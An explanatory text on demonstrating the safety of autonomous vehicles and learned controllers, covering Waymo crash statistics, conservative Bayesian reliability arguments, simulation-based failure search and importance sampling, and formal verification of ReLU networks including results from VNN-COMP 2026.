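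Using redundancy to achieve very low failure rates depends on the programs failing independently. If two separately written programs each fail on one flight in 100,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same flight only once in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can confirm this independence by experiment at such low rates, and that experiments with multiple versions have produced evidence against it.

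### Waymo's record on injuries and deaths

Road injuries are far more common than road deaths, so by the 3/b rule it takes far less driving to show that a fleet injures fewer people than human drivers do than to show that it kills fewer.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Failure-free miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million |
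| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

The first two rates come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. They describe human drivers in the places where it operates. The third is the national rate for 2013. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with the human benchmark of 3.77, and 0.01 crashes with serious injury or worse, compared with 0.21.

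The second comparison rests on a very small count. Waymo's percentages work out to about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three is about 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the upper limit on the rate at 0.03 crashes per million miles. That is less than a sixth of the benchmark, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

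The published figures for the same miles can't yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, although they are compatible with a much lower rate. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. It does include them in "serious injury or worse", so at most about three of the crashes in that category can have been fatal. If none was, the 95% upper limit is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human death rate in 2013. If one was, the limit rises to 1.75, and if all three were, to 2.9.

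Waymo offers simulation as indirect evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The study included only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't show whether driverless cars would cause new kinds of fatal crashes.

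### Objections to the comparison

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) describes one from July, after the period that the published figures cover. According to Waymo, another car hit a pedestrian who was pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo. Waymo would probably count this as a serious-injury crash. The human benchmark follows the same rule, so this doesn't bias the comparison, but the rates measure involvement in crashes, not driving errors. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

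Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. A taxi fleet's record resembles that of one driver, so Waymo divides the number of crashed vehicles by the miles driven, both for human drivers and for its own cars. Comparing Waymo's rate with the usual national count of crashes per mile would make its cars look almost twice as bad as they are.

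Waymo lists most of the benchmark's other limitations. The comparison leaves out freeways, and it adjusts for which parts of a city the cars drive in but not for the time of day. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and no public data allow a comparison with sober drivers or with human taxi drivers. Waymo also raises the human rate of crashes causing any injury to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, but that is a national estimate and may not fit every city.

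These are reasonable objections, but to overturn the result for serious injuries they would have to account for a factor of at least six. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. If the share is similar for serious injuries, removing all of those crashes would lower the benchmark from 0.21 to about 0.12, still roughly four times Waymo's upper limit. The age of the cars seems to matter even less. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims for its cars than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models.

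A more awkward gap is that the comparison excludes crashes a driverless car helps to cause without touching anyone. In October 2025, a Waymo that the company hadn't cleared for freeways took a wrong turn onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. Understanding AI reports that an SUV tried to go round it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison would exclude this crash both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. It excludes such crashes for human drivers too, but if driverless cars stop in bad places more often than people do, the exclusion favours driverless cars.

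The company also pools the miles from all its software releases, which matters much more for deaths than for injuries. Suppose a fleet drove 270 million miles without a death, split evenly among nine releases. Those miles support an upper limit of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles for the average release. The newest release's own 30 million miles support a much higher limit of 10 deaths per 100 million miles. A release five times as deadly as a human driver would still have about a one in five chance of driving 30 million miles without a death.

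A bad release would show up quickly in injury crashes. Over 30 million miles, a release as good as Waymo's average would have about 20, while one no better than human drivers would have about 113. Waymo defends pooling data across releases by arguing that recent miles dominate the total and that splitting the data weakens every comparison. It uses a separate safety case to decide whether to release new software. What an update changed determines how far the old version's record can count towards the new one.

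### Starting from a prior belief

The 3/b rule leaves out anything the engineers knew before the first mile, but Bayesian statistics can include it. An assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of r, and each mile without a failure shifts some probability towards the lower values. But a failure-free record contains little information, so the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, and nobody can justify an exact shape for rates around one in ten billion.

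Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. The assessor states a single belief, for example that there is a 90% chance that r is at or below some very low rate ε. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Call the stated probability θ, and suppose that ε is well below b. A pessimist has to decide where to put the other 1 − θ. Any of it placed between ε and b would count in the company's favour, so all of it goes above b. It goes only just above, because among the bad fleets those are the likeliest to produce a clean record by luck. The pessimist then puts all of θ at ε itself, since among the good fleets that one is the least likely to produce a clean record. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that r is no higher than b after n clean miles is at least

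θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn)]

Odds make this easier to follow. The assessor starts with odds of θ to 1 − θ in favour of the claim, and n clean miles multiply them by e^((b − ε)n). A 95% belief means odds of 19 to 1, so the miles needed are

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (b − ε)

The results below use the human death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ for b and 10⁻¹⁰, about a hundred times lower, for ε.

| Prior belief θ | Starting odds | Factor the driving must supply | Failure-free miles |
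|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 to 1 | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 19 | 273 million |
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 171 | 476 million |

The formula agrees with the theorem published by Zhao and colleagues, who prove that the worst prior always consists of two points. When the record has no failures, those points are ε and b. They use the exact (1 − r)ⁿ instead of the exponential above, but the difference is negligible at such low rates. They give the figures of 69 million and 476 million miles, and the 273 million follows from their equation when θ is 0.5. Their theorem also shows that no amount of failure-free driving can support a limit below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about how r is distributed below that point.

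### Why the prior carries the argument

The reduction from 275 million miles to 69 million comes entirely from the assessor's prior belief, and an assessor who was already 95% confident would need no driving at all. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without killing anyone, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that roughly doubles the odds that the fleet is safer.

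That opening belief is also very strong, because it means being 90% confident, before the cars have gone into service, that they are a hundred times safer than human drivers. Establishing a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ with 90% confidence by driving alone would take about 23 billion failure-free miles, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues suggest a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers could verify by conventional methods because it contains no learned components. They would then check what share of similar systems, verified to the same standard, had turned out to be as good as claimed. This is sensible, but an emergency stop prevents a death only if something triggers it in time, and the taxis rely on the learned detector to detect pedestrians.

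A strong prior also makes the argument very sensitive to a single death. For θ = 0.9, one death raises the theorem's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, because it changes the worst-case prior. That prior now puts the good fleets at the lowest fatality rate that Zhao and colleagues consider physically possible, 10⁻¹⁵, at which a death would be almost inconceivable. The death is therefore very strong evidence that the fleet is not a good one, and it takes far more miles without another death to restore the assessor's confidence.

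All of these calculations also assume that miles are independent, but failures may cluster, for instance when a storm or a faulty map affects many cars at once. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor assign some probability, φ, to the possibility that one failure makes another more likely. In the extreme case, either every mile in the test is failure-free or every mile has a failure. Such a fleet, even if it is bad, will almost certainly produce a clean record however far it drives, so more failure-free miles don't help rule it out.

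Even if the good fleets could never fail, confidence in the claim could then never exceed about θ/(θ + φ). With θ at 0.9, a 5% suspicion of clustering keeps it just below 95%, however long the clean record. If the good fleets have a small failure rate, as any real fleet would, confidence rises at first but eventually falls, because an extremely long clean record is improbable even for them. Salako and Zhao conclude that an assessor needs separate evidence against the pessimistic explanations for a clean record, such as tests that were too easy or an oracle that missed failures.

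The worst prior also depends on the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) examines the claim that the software will handle the next m demands without a failure, which has a different worst prior. A taxi company that had calculated a cautious figure for "the death rate is below the human one" couldn't reuse the same prior to promise a year without deaths. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing a prior for a different claim produces results that are too optimistic.

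Driving in simulation can also strengthen the prior, as far as engineers can trust the simulator. Simulated miles are cheap and hurt nobody, and engineers can use rare-event methods to make failures more frequent and then correct the estimate to account for the increase.

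## Searching simulations for failures

A simulator lets the taxi company create situations that it could not safely stage on a street, and repeat them millions of times. Choosing the situations at random is slow, because the taxi drives normally on most simulated trips. If one trip in a million ends in a collision and each trip takes a second of computing, estimating that probability with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 million trips, or just over three years on one computer. Engineers therefore use algorithms that steer the simulation towards failures. They choose the algorithm based on whether they want to find any failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure.

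Mykel Kochenderfer's group at Stanford developed many of these algorithms. MIT Press plans to publish *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer and three co-authors, in November 2026. Penguin Random House describes a course that covers search and failure-probability methods, then formal methods, explainability and runtime monitoring.

### Falsification

Falsification searches for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate its specification. A pass-or-fail result can't guide the search towards a violation, because a taxi passes whether it misses a pedestrian by 10 centimetres or 10 metres. Engineers therefore score each run by how close it came to a violation. If they write the specification in a formal logic, they can calculate a score called robustness, which is positive if the run satisfied the specification and negative if it didn't.

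Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. If h and v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet, the robustness at any moment is the larger of h − 500 and v − 100, because enough separation in either direction satisfies the rule. Aircraft 700 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically have a robustness of 200. The robustness of the whole run is the lowest value at any moment.

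For a taxi and a child at the kerb, the score could be the smallest gap between them. The algorithm simulates one run and finds, say, a gap of 4 metres. It then changes the disturbances slightly and runs the simulation again. If the child sets off half a second later, the gap shrinks to 1.5 metres, so the algorithm keeps that change and tries others. Adding some glare delays the detector, and the taxi hits the child. General-purpose optimisers can run this search. The Stanford AI Lab lists several that researchers have used, including genetic algorithms, which combine parts of the most dangerous runs so far.

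Other algorithms build a run piece by piece. A rapidly exploring random tree picks a traffic situation the search hasn't reached, finds the closest one it has reached, and looks for a disturbance that leads from there towards the unreached situation. According to the Stanford AI Lab, this method found failures of an adaptive cruise control system in which the car ahead moved in complicated ways that random sampling would rarely have produced. But the method needs a measure of distance between situations, and it isn't obvious whether a difference of two metres in position should count as larger or smaller than a difference of one metre per second in speed.

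The score can also steer the search badly. If two aircraft at similar altitudes are 5,000 feet apart horizontally, the robustness is 4,500 whatever their exact vertical separation, so bringing them to the same altitude doesn't change the score. Many searches also stop at a local minimum, where every small change makes the run safer even though a very different run would end in a crash. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety. According to the Stanford AI Lab, how much confidence such a search justifies is an open problem. Ruling out failures altogether requires a proof, such as a reachability analysis.

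### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification can produce failures too unlikely to be worth fixing, so adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. It treats the environment as a decision-maker that chooses a disturbance at every time step and receives a reward for each choice. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define the reward as follows:

| Situation | Reward |
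|---|---|
| The run ends in a failure | R_E, a constant that is zero or more |
| The run ends without a failure | −d, where d is the miss distance |
| Any earlier step | log p(x given s), the log-likelihood of disturbance x in state s |

The miss distance guides the search until it finds a failure, much as robustness does. After that, the logarithms matter most. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the run with the highest total is the most likely. Suppose two runs both end in a collision after three steps. In one, the steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, so the run has a probability of 0.01 and a total log-likelihood of −4.6. In the other, a pedestrian behaves normally for two steps, each with a probability of 0.9, and then does something that happens once in a thousand times. That run has a probability of 0.0008 and a total of −7.1, so the algorithm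 ranks the first run higher. The gap between R_E and −d has to be large enough that even an unlikely failure scores higher than an ordinary trip.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes as compiled software whose internal state the testers couldn't read, so they could control only the random seeds, the numbers that determine the output of the simulator's random number generator. Each seed determined how the simulated pilots would fly for the next second.

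The algorithm, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, keeps a tree of the seeds it has tried. On each pass it follows the branches with the best scores. A branch's score is the average reward of earlier runs through it, plus a bonus if the algorithm has rarely tried it. The algorithm then adds a new seed, completes the run at random and updates the scores. Replaying the seeds from a failed run reproduces the failure exactly, which is the first step in debugging it.

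The failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. The search found this failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain sampling with the same computing time found none. These counts aren't failure rates, because the researchers started from positions that tend to lead to conflict and the search then chose the pilots' actions. For the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, the researchers couldn't tell whether no failure was possible or the search had missed it.

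Several of the two-aircraft failures happened because pilots take about five seconds to respond. In one, the system told the higher aircraft to climb, but by the time its pilot began the climb, it was below the other aircraft.

 

The three-aircraft searches exposed a weakness in the system's design, which coordinates aircraft in pairs. Normally an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others stays level while they go around it, but in rare encounters all three receive conflicting messages and none moves out of the way. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

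A variant of the method runs two systems in parallel and rewards disturbances that make only one of them fail. From 2,700 starting positions, Lee and colleagues found 28 runs in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and 39 in which only TCAS failed. This agrees with large sets of plain simulations, in which ACAS X had between 17% and 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS. The taxi company could use the same technique on each software update to look for trips that the old release handled safely and the new one doesn't.

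Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) argue in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that finding the most likely failure is useful partly because its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. The bound applies to each failure separately, not to their combined probability, and it holds only if the search has found the true maximum. They acknowledge that the method can settle on a local maximum and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scene.

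### Importance sampling

To estimate the total probability, engineers can make failures common in the simulation and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. They replace the disturbance model p(x) with a second distribution q(x), called the proposal, which produces dangerous disturbances more often. Each run then receives a weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). If the proposal makes a disturbance a thousand times more common than it really is, a failure with that disturbance counts as a thousandth of a failure. For N runs, the estimate is

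P̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) · 1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ}

where the last factor is one for a failure and zero otherwise.

Suppose the only disturbance is an error in the taxi's estimate of the distance to a pedestrian, scaled to follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The taxi brakes too late if the error exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of 1.02 × 10⁻⁶.

Now move the mean of the sampling distribution to 4.75, so that about half the runs fail. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives the weight

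w(x) = exp(−4.75x + 4.75²/2)

If the first four errors are 3.8, 4.2, 4.9 and 5.5, the first two runs are safe and count as zero. The other two have weights of 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.4 × 10⁻⁶. Adding these and dividing by four gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is already the right order of magnitude.

The number of runs needed for a given precision depends on how much a single run's contribution varies. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) measures this by dividing the variance of one run's contribution by the square of the failure probability. The ratio is about 983,000 for plain sampling and 5.4 for the shifted distribution. The number of runs needed for a typical error of 10% is this ratio divided by 0.1², which is about 98 million plain runs or 540 shifted ones.

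The example is easy because the failure threshold is known in advance. With a real taxi, the engineers have to find a good proposal as they go. The cross-entropy method starts with a proposal close to the disturbance model, simulates some runs, and fits a new proposal to the most dangerous ones. It repeats these steps until the proposal produces failures regularly.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) instead fits a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts which inputs cause failures, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The algorithm runs the simulator on inputs where the prediction is uncertain, inputs along the predicted edge of the failure region, and likely inputs inside that region. It then uses the statistical model to estimate the failure probability. Moss and colleagues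 applied the method to a neural network that detects runways, and reported that the work was supplementing the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The search had only two inputs, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, so it could cover the possibilities far more thoroughly than a search over city traffic could.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. In the distance-error example, about one run in ten has an error above 1.28. Among those runs, about one in ten has an error above 2.33, and the same pattern continues for thresholds of 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75. Multiplying the six probabilities of about 0.1 gives a probability of about one in a million for an error above 4.75.

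The algorithm starts with, say, 1,000 plain runs and keeps the 100 with the largest errors. It makes small random changes to these to create 900 new runs, rejecting any that fall below the current threshold and accepting the others at rates that preserve their relative likelihood under the disturbance model. It then keeps the 100 most extreme runs and repeats the process, using about 5,500 runs in total. The estimate's typical error would be about 23% if the runs were independent, and is larger because each new run starts from an old one. The method is less precise than the well-placed importance sampler, but the engineers didn't have to know where to place a sampling distribution. For a taxi, they could rank runs by the smallest gap to a pedestrian instead of by the error.

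### Missed failure regions

Suppose the taxi has a second way to crash. When its distance error is below −4.5, it brakes hard for a pedestrian who is still far away, and the van behind runs into it. The true failure probability is then 4.4 × 10⁻⁶. An engineer who has found only the first failure still samples distance errors around 4.75, where an error below −4.5 occurs about once in 10²⁰ runs. After 540 runs, the estimate will be about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ with an apparent error of 10%. The estimate leaves out more than three quarters of the risk, and nothing in the results indicates a problem.

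Arief and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a failure region with two parts. A sampler that misses one part underestimates the probability of failure, while the usual check on its precision looks sound. The estimator is still mathematically unbiased, because the normal distribution gives every error some chance of appearing. An error of −4.5 would appear with a weight of about 150 trillion and pull the average up to the right value, but only once in an astronomical number of runs, far more than any company will do.

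This also happens in small experiments. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tested a controller that balances a pendulum, which can fall left or right. The cross-entropy method learned to produce falls in only one direction. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, with a spread of only five percentage points over ten trials, so repeating the calculation would have made an engineer more confident in the wrong answer. Subset simulation can fail in the same way if all the runs it keeps at an early step lead towards the same kind of crash.

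One precaution, used in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), is to draw a share α of the runs from a distribution that targets known failures and the rest from the original disturbance model. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α), which makes it possible to calculate an upper limit on the failure probability that holds with a stated confidence. In a test on a simulated quadrotor drone with a true failure probability of about 0.0137, a million runs gave a limit of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for plain sampling.

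That failure probability is above 1%, and the guarantee requires many more runs when failures are rarer. One term in the formula is at least 8.6/N at 95% confidence, even if none of the runs fails. Supporting a limit of one in a million therefore takes at least 8.6 million runs, compared with 3 million plain runs under the 3/b rule for failure-free operation. Without further assumptions, a large number of runs is unavoidable. If a failure region could be anywhere, the targeted runs are not guaranteed to find it, and the plain runs find it only at its natural rate.

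Arief and colleagues avoid some of this work by assuming that making a dangerous disturbance more extreme never makes it safe. Their method learns a region that contains all the failures and estimates the probability of that larger region, so it overestimates the probability of failure. The assumption is reasonable for a delay in braking, since a longer delay is always worse, but wrong for a pedestrian's walking speed, because someone who walks faster may cross the road before the taxi arrives.

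### Long runs with many disturbances

A twenty-second trip with five disturbances, updated ten times a second, contains 1,000 random numbers. A proposal for such a trip has to raise the few that matter without changing the others. If it also shifts ten irrelevant numbers by a tenth of a standard deviation each, the 540 runs in the earlier example increase to about 610. With a thousand such shifts, they increase to 14 million, because the small errors in the weights multiply.

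Delecki and colleagues reduce the problem by learning a rule that chooses the next disturbance from the current state, instead of a separate distribution for every moment of the trip. For the pendulum, the rule pushes it further in whichever direction it is leaning, which covers both kinds of fall. They compared the methods on four simulated systems with 50,000 runs per trial. The table shows the average error in the estimated failure probability and its spread over ten trials.

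| System | Random disturbances per run | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | −39% ± 99 | −54% ± 5 | −4% ± 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | +30% ± 55 | −18% ± 50 | −5% ± 27 |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 500 | +15% ± 36 | −22% ± 11 | −2% ± 13 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1,200 | +39% ± 88 | +63% ± 175 | +6% ± 10 |

The new method did best on all four. However, Delecki and colleagues could check it only because the true failure probabilities, between 2 and 7 in 100,000, were high enough to measure with 10 million plain runs. Even with that many runs, the reference value for the pendulum is based on about 200 failures and is uncertain by about 7%. There would be no reference value for a system that fails once in a billion runs.

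Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied a harder case, driving in traffic, in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*). They trained the simulated cars around the vehicle under test to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments, and used weights to correct the resulting crash rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, and the few informative moments get lost. Their method removes the uneventful states from the training data and connects the critical ones, so the network learns only from moments that affect safety.

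They reported that this made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than simulating natural driving, which is enough to turn years of simulation into hours. They also tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, adding simulated vehicles to what it perceived. The method can still miss a failure region, because the simulated drivers can raise the frequency only of manoeuvres that they have learned in training to classify as dangerous.

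### What industry testers think of these methods

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked 21 practitioners at one large car company to assess recent research. They focused on end-to-end driving systems, in which a learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions without the usual separate modules. Of the 17 papers they selected, 16 were about generating dangerous scenarios.

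The practitioners said they already used techniques such as subset simulation, and the main limitation was the large number of variables in a scenario. They were more doubtful about some reinforcement learning methods. An algorithm that is rewarded for any broken requirement, such as a speed limit, may produce scenes that are hard to interpret and unlike real traffic. They also questioned tests that alter individual pixels, because a real camera might never record such a picture. But they considered a test with a misleading pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt highly relevant, because they had seen clothing colours cause a system to miss people.

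They also valued a method that calculates the hardest situations a car could still handle, given its braking distance and acceleration. This avoids wasting effort on crashes that no software could prevent, and small differences between two releases are easiest to see near that limit. The more mundane obstacles included storing many scenarios as recordings that engineers couldn't freely modify, and tools that didn't yet support arbitrary simulation on a large scale. These are opinions from workshops at a single company, but they suggest that better search algorithms alone won't solve the testers' problems. When five practitioners rated 12 open questions for importance and urgency, the credibility of simulation scored 4.20 out of 5, close to the highest score, 4.40.

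### Simulator fidelity

Simulator fidelity is how closely simulated runs match real ones in the same conditions. To measure it for the taxi's motion, engineers can replay the steering and braking commands from a real trip and compare the simulated path with the recorded one. For the cameras, they can rebuild a real street scene in the simulator and check whether the detector finds the same pedestrians at the same distances in both. For pedestrian behavior, they compare distributions, such as how often people step into the road and how large a gap they leave, because simulated pedestrians don't need to copy particular people.

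A small mismatch can matter a great deal. In the earlier braking example, the taxi brakes at 6 metres per second squared and stops a little over 3 metres short of the pedestrian. If the real brakes manage only 5 on a wet road, it stops 15 centimetres short. Dietrich and colleagues measured a similar effect for adaptive cruise control. They took starting positions and speeds that a simple model classed as safe, assuming the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared. When they simulated these with braking at 3, which is typical of motorway driving, the car hit the one in front in about one run in 118.

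Engineers can check the simulator best for ordinary driving, because recorded trips consist mostly of it. A search algorithm moves the simulation away from ordinary driving, so the failures it finds may come from errors in the simulator rather than faults in the taxi. Engineers can check a simulated failure by repeating it on a track with the real car and a dummy. Track tests can confirm individual failures, but confirming a failure probability of one in a million would take millions of real trips.

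Even a perfect simulation of the taxi and the street gives the wrong probability if the disturbance model is wrong. In the distance-error example, if the true standard deviation is 1.1 instead of 1, an error above 4.75 is about eight times as likely, and running more simulations with the old model would only make the wrong estimate more precise. The probabilities of rare disturbances are the hardest to estimate from data, yet they influence the result most. Developers who test language models in simulated conversations have the same problem, because their results depend on assumptions about what users will write.

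Assumptions about timing can matter even more. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different moments are independent. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing ten particular frames in a row is 10⁻²⁰. But if a shop window causes the misses, as in the earlier example, the real chance is roughly the chance that somebody walks past it. A modelling error can also make a system look worse than it is. The aircraft simulator left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic, so Lee and colleagues believe that sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are even rarer than their model predicts.

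A disturbance model can also go out of date, for example when pedestrians adapt to the taxis and step out more often. If the taxi software hasn't changed, the company can reuse its old simulated runs and recalculate their weights with the new p(x). This works only if the old proposal produced enough runs with pedestrians stepping out. Otherwise a handful of runs with very large weights will determine the estimate, and the company has to run new simulations.

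## Proving that a system stays within limits

A proof, unlike a search through simulated trips, covers every input in a stated range, including those nobody thought to simulate. It requires a mathematical description of the system and a specification written in the same terms. Engineers can supply both for a small neural network and for some controllers that keep learning while in use.

### A network with two neurons

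Most of the networks that researchers verify use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Consider a network with two of them, whose input x lies between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose y is a braking command, and engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 1.2. The quickest method is to pass intervals through the network instead of numbers. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, as does the second. Adding the two intervals gives [0, 2]. The output y always stays within this range, but the range is too wide to prove the claim. For y to reach 2, both ReLUs would have to output 1 at once, but the first does so only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both ReLUs depending on the same x.

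Splitting the input range at x = 0.5, where the first ReLU switches on, solves the problem. Below 0.5, the first ReLU outputs zero, so y = 1 − x, which falls from 1 to 0.5. Above 0.5, both ReLUs output their inputs unchanged, so y = (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x, which rises from 0.5 to 1. Each piece is a straight line, so its minimum and maximum are at its endpoints. The true range is therefore [0.5, 1], and the claim holds.

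The best current tools first try to avoid splitting by bounding each ReLU between two straight lines. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(2x − 1) is never more than x, so y is at most x + (1 − x) = 1. A ReLU's output is also never less than half its input, so y is at least (x − 0.5) + (1 − x) = 0.5. In this example, the lines give the exact range of y. In larger networks, the bounds are usually wider than the exact range, even after the tool adjusts the lines' slopes to tighten them, and the tool then has to split.

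A ReLU needs a split only if its input can be either positive or negative. With n such ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, each with its own linear formula. For 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Many never occur, and a tool can discard a whole group once its bounds prove the claim for that group. But no known method avoids exponential growth in every case, and there is good reason to think none exists.

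Verifying a ReLU network can be hard because such a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If s is the number of true parts in a clause, then 1 − ReLU(1 − s) equals 1 when the clause is satisfied and 0 when it isn't. A few more ReLUs can detect inputs other than 0 and 1, so that the specification can exclude them. A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would also quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

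### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and therefore hard in general, but they also showed that some useful cases could be solved. Their program treated a network as a set of linear equations plus ReLU constraints, and considered a ReLU's active and inactive cases separately only when necessary. They applied it to ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for which researchers had trained 45 small networks to replace a large lookup table. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft. They checked ten properties, including that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some queries took seconds, others took days, and some did not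 finish.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Image classifiers are harder to verify than the ACAS Xu networks.

| Networks | Queries | Settled by the best tool |
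|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 13,000 parameters each | 186 | 100% |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet classifier, 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 80% |
| Classifiers trained to make robustness easier to prove | 60 | 63% |

The largest network did better than smaller ones partly because some of its queries changed only one pixel. The lower percentages understate how well the tools would do on ordinary images, because the CIFAR-100 organisers removed queries that a simple method could prove, and six in ten of the queries in the last row had already taken the winning tool more than 100 seconds.

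Making a network easier to verify also makes it less accurate. One of the specially trained classifiers labelled 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the winning tool could prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changed by up to 2. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A detector with such low accuracy would be of little use to a taxi company, even with strong proofs about it.

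The reliability of a proof also depends on the tool that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner had one such result. The runner-up had none, although two researchers had produced it in two months with Claude Code, a programming agent. Some errors may have gone unnoticed. One tool reported proofs for all 200 queries about a type of network called a vision transformer, while the overall winner proved only 123 of them. Under the rules, a reported proof counts unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed most queries with known counterexamples. The results therefore can't show whether that tool was unusually good or wrong. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

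### Closing the loop

A controller's commands change the situation it faces next, so engineers also need to verify the controller and its surroundings together. They add a model of the plant, meaning whatever the controller controls. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states and calculates every command the controller could give in any of them. It then uses the plant model to find the set of states that could follow, and repeats the process. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, such as a collision, the system is safe for the number of steps analyzed.

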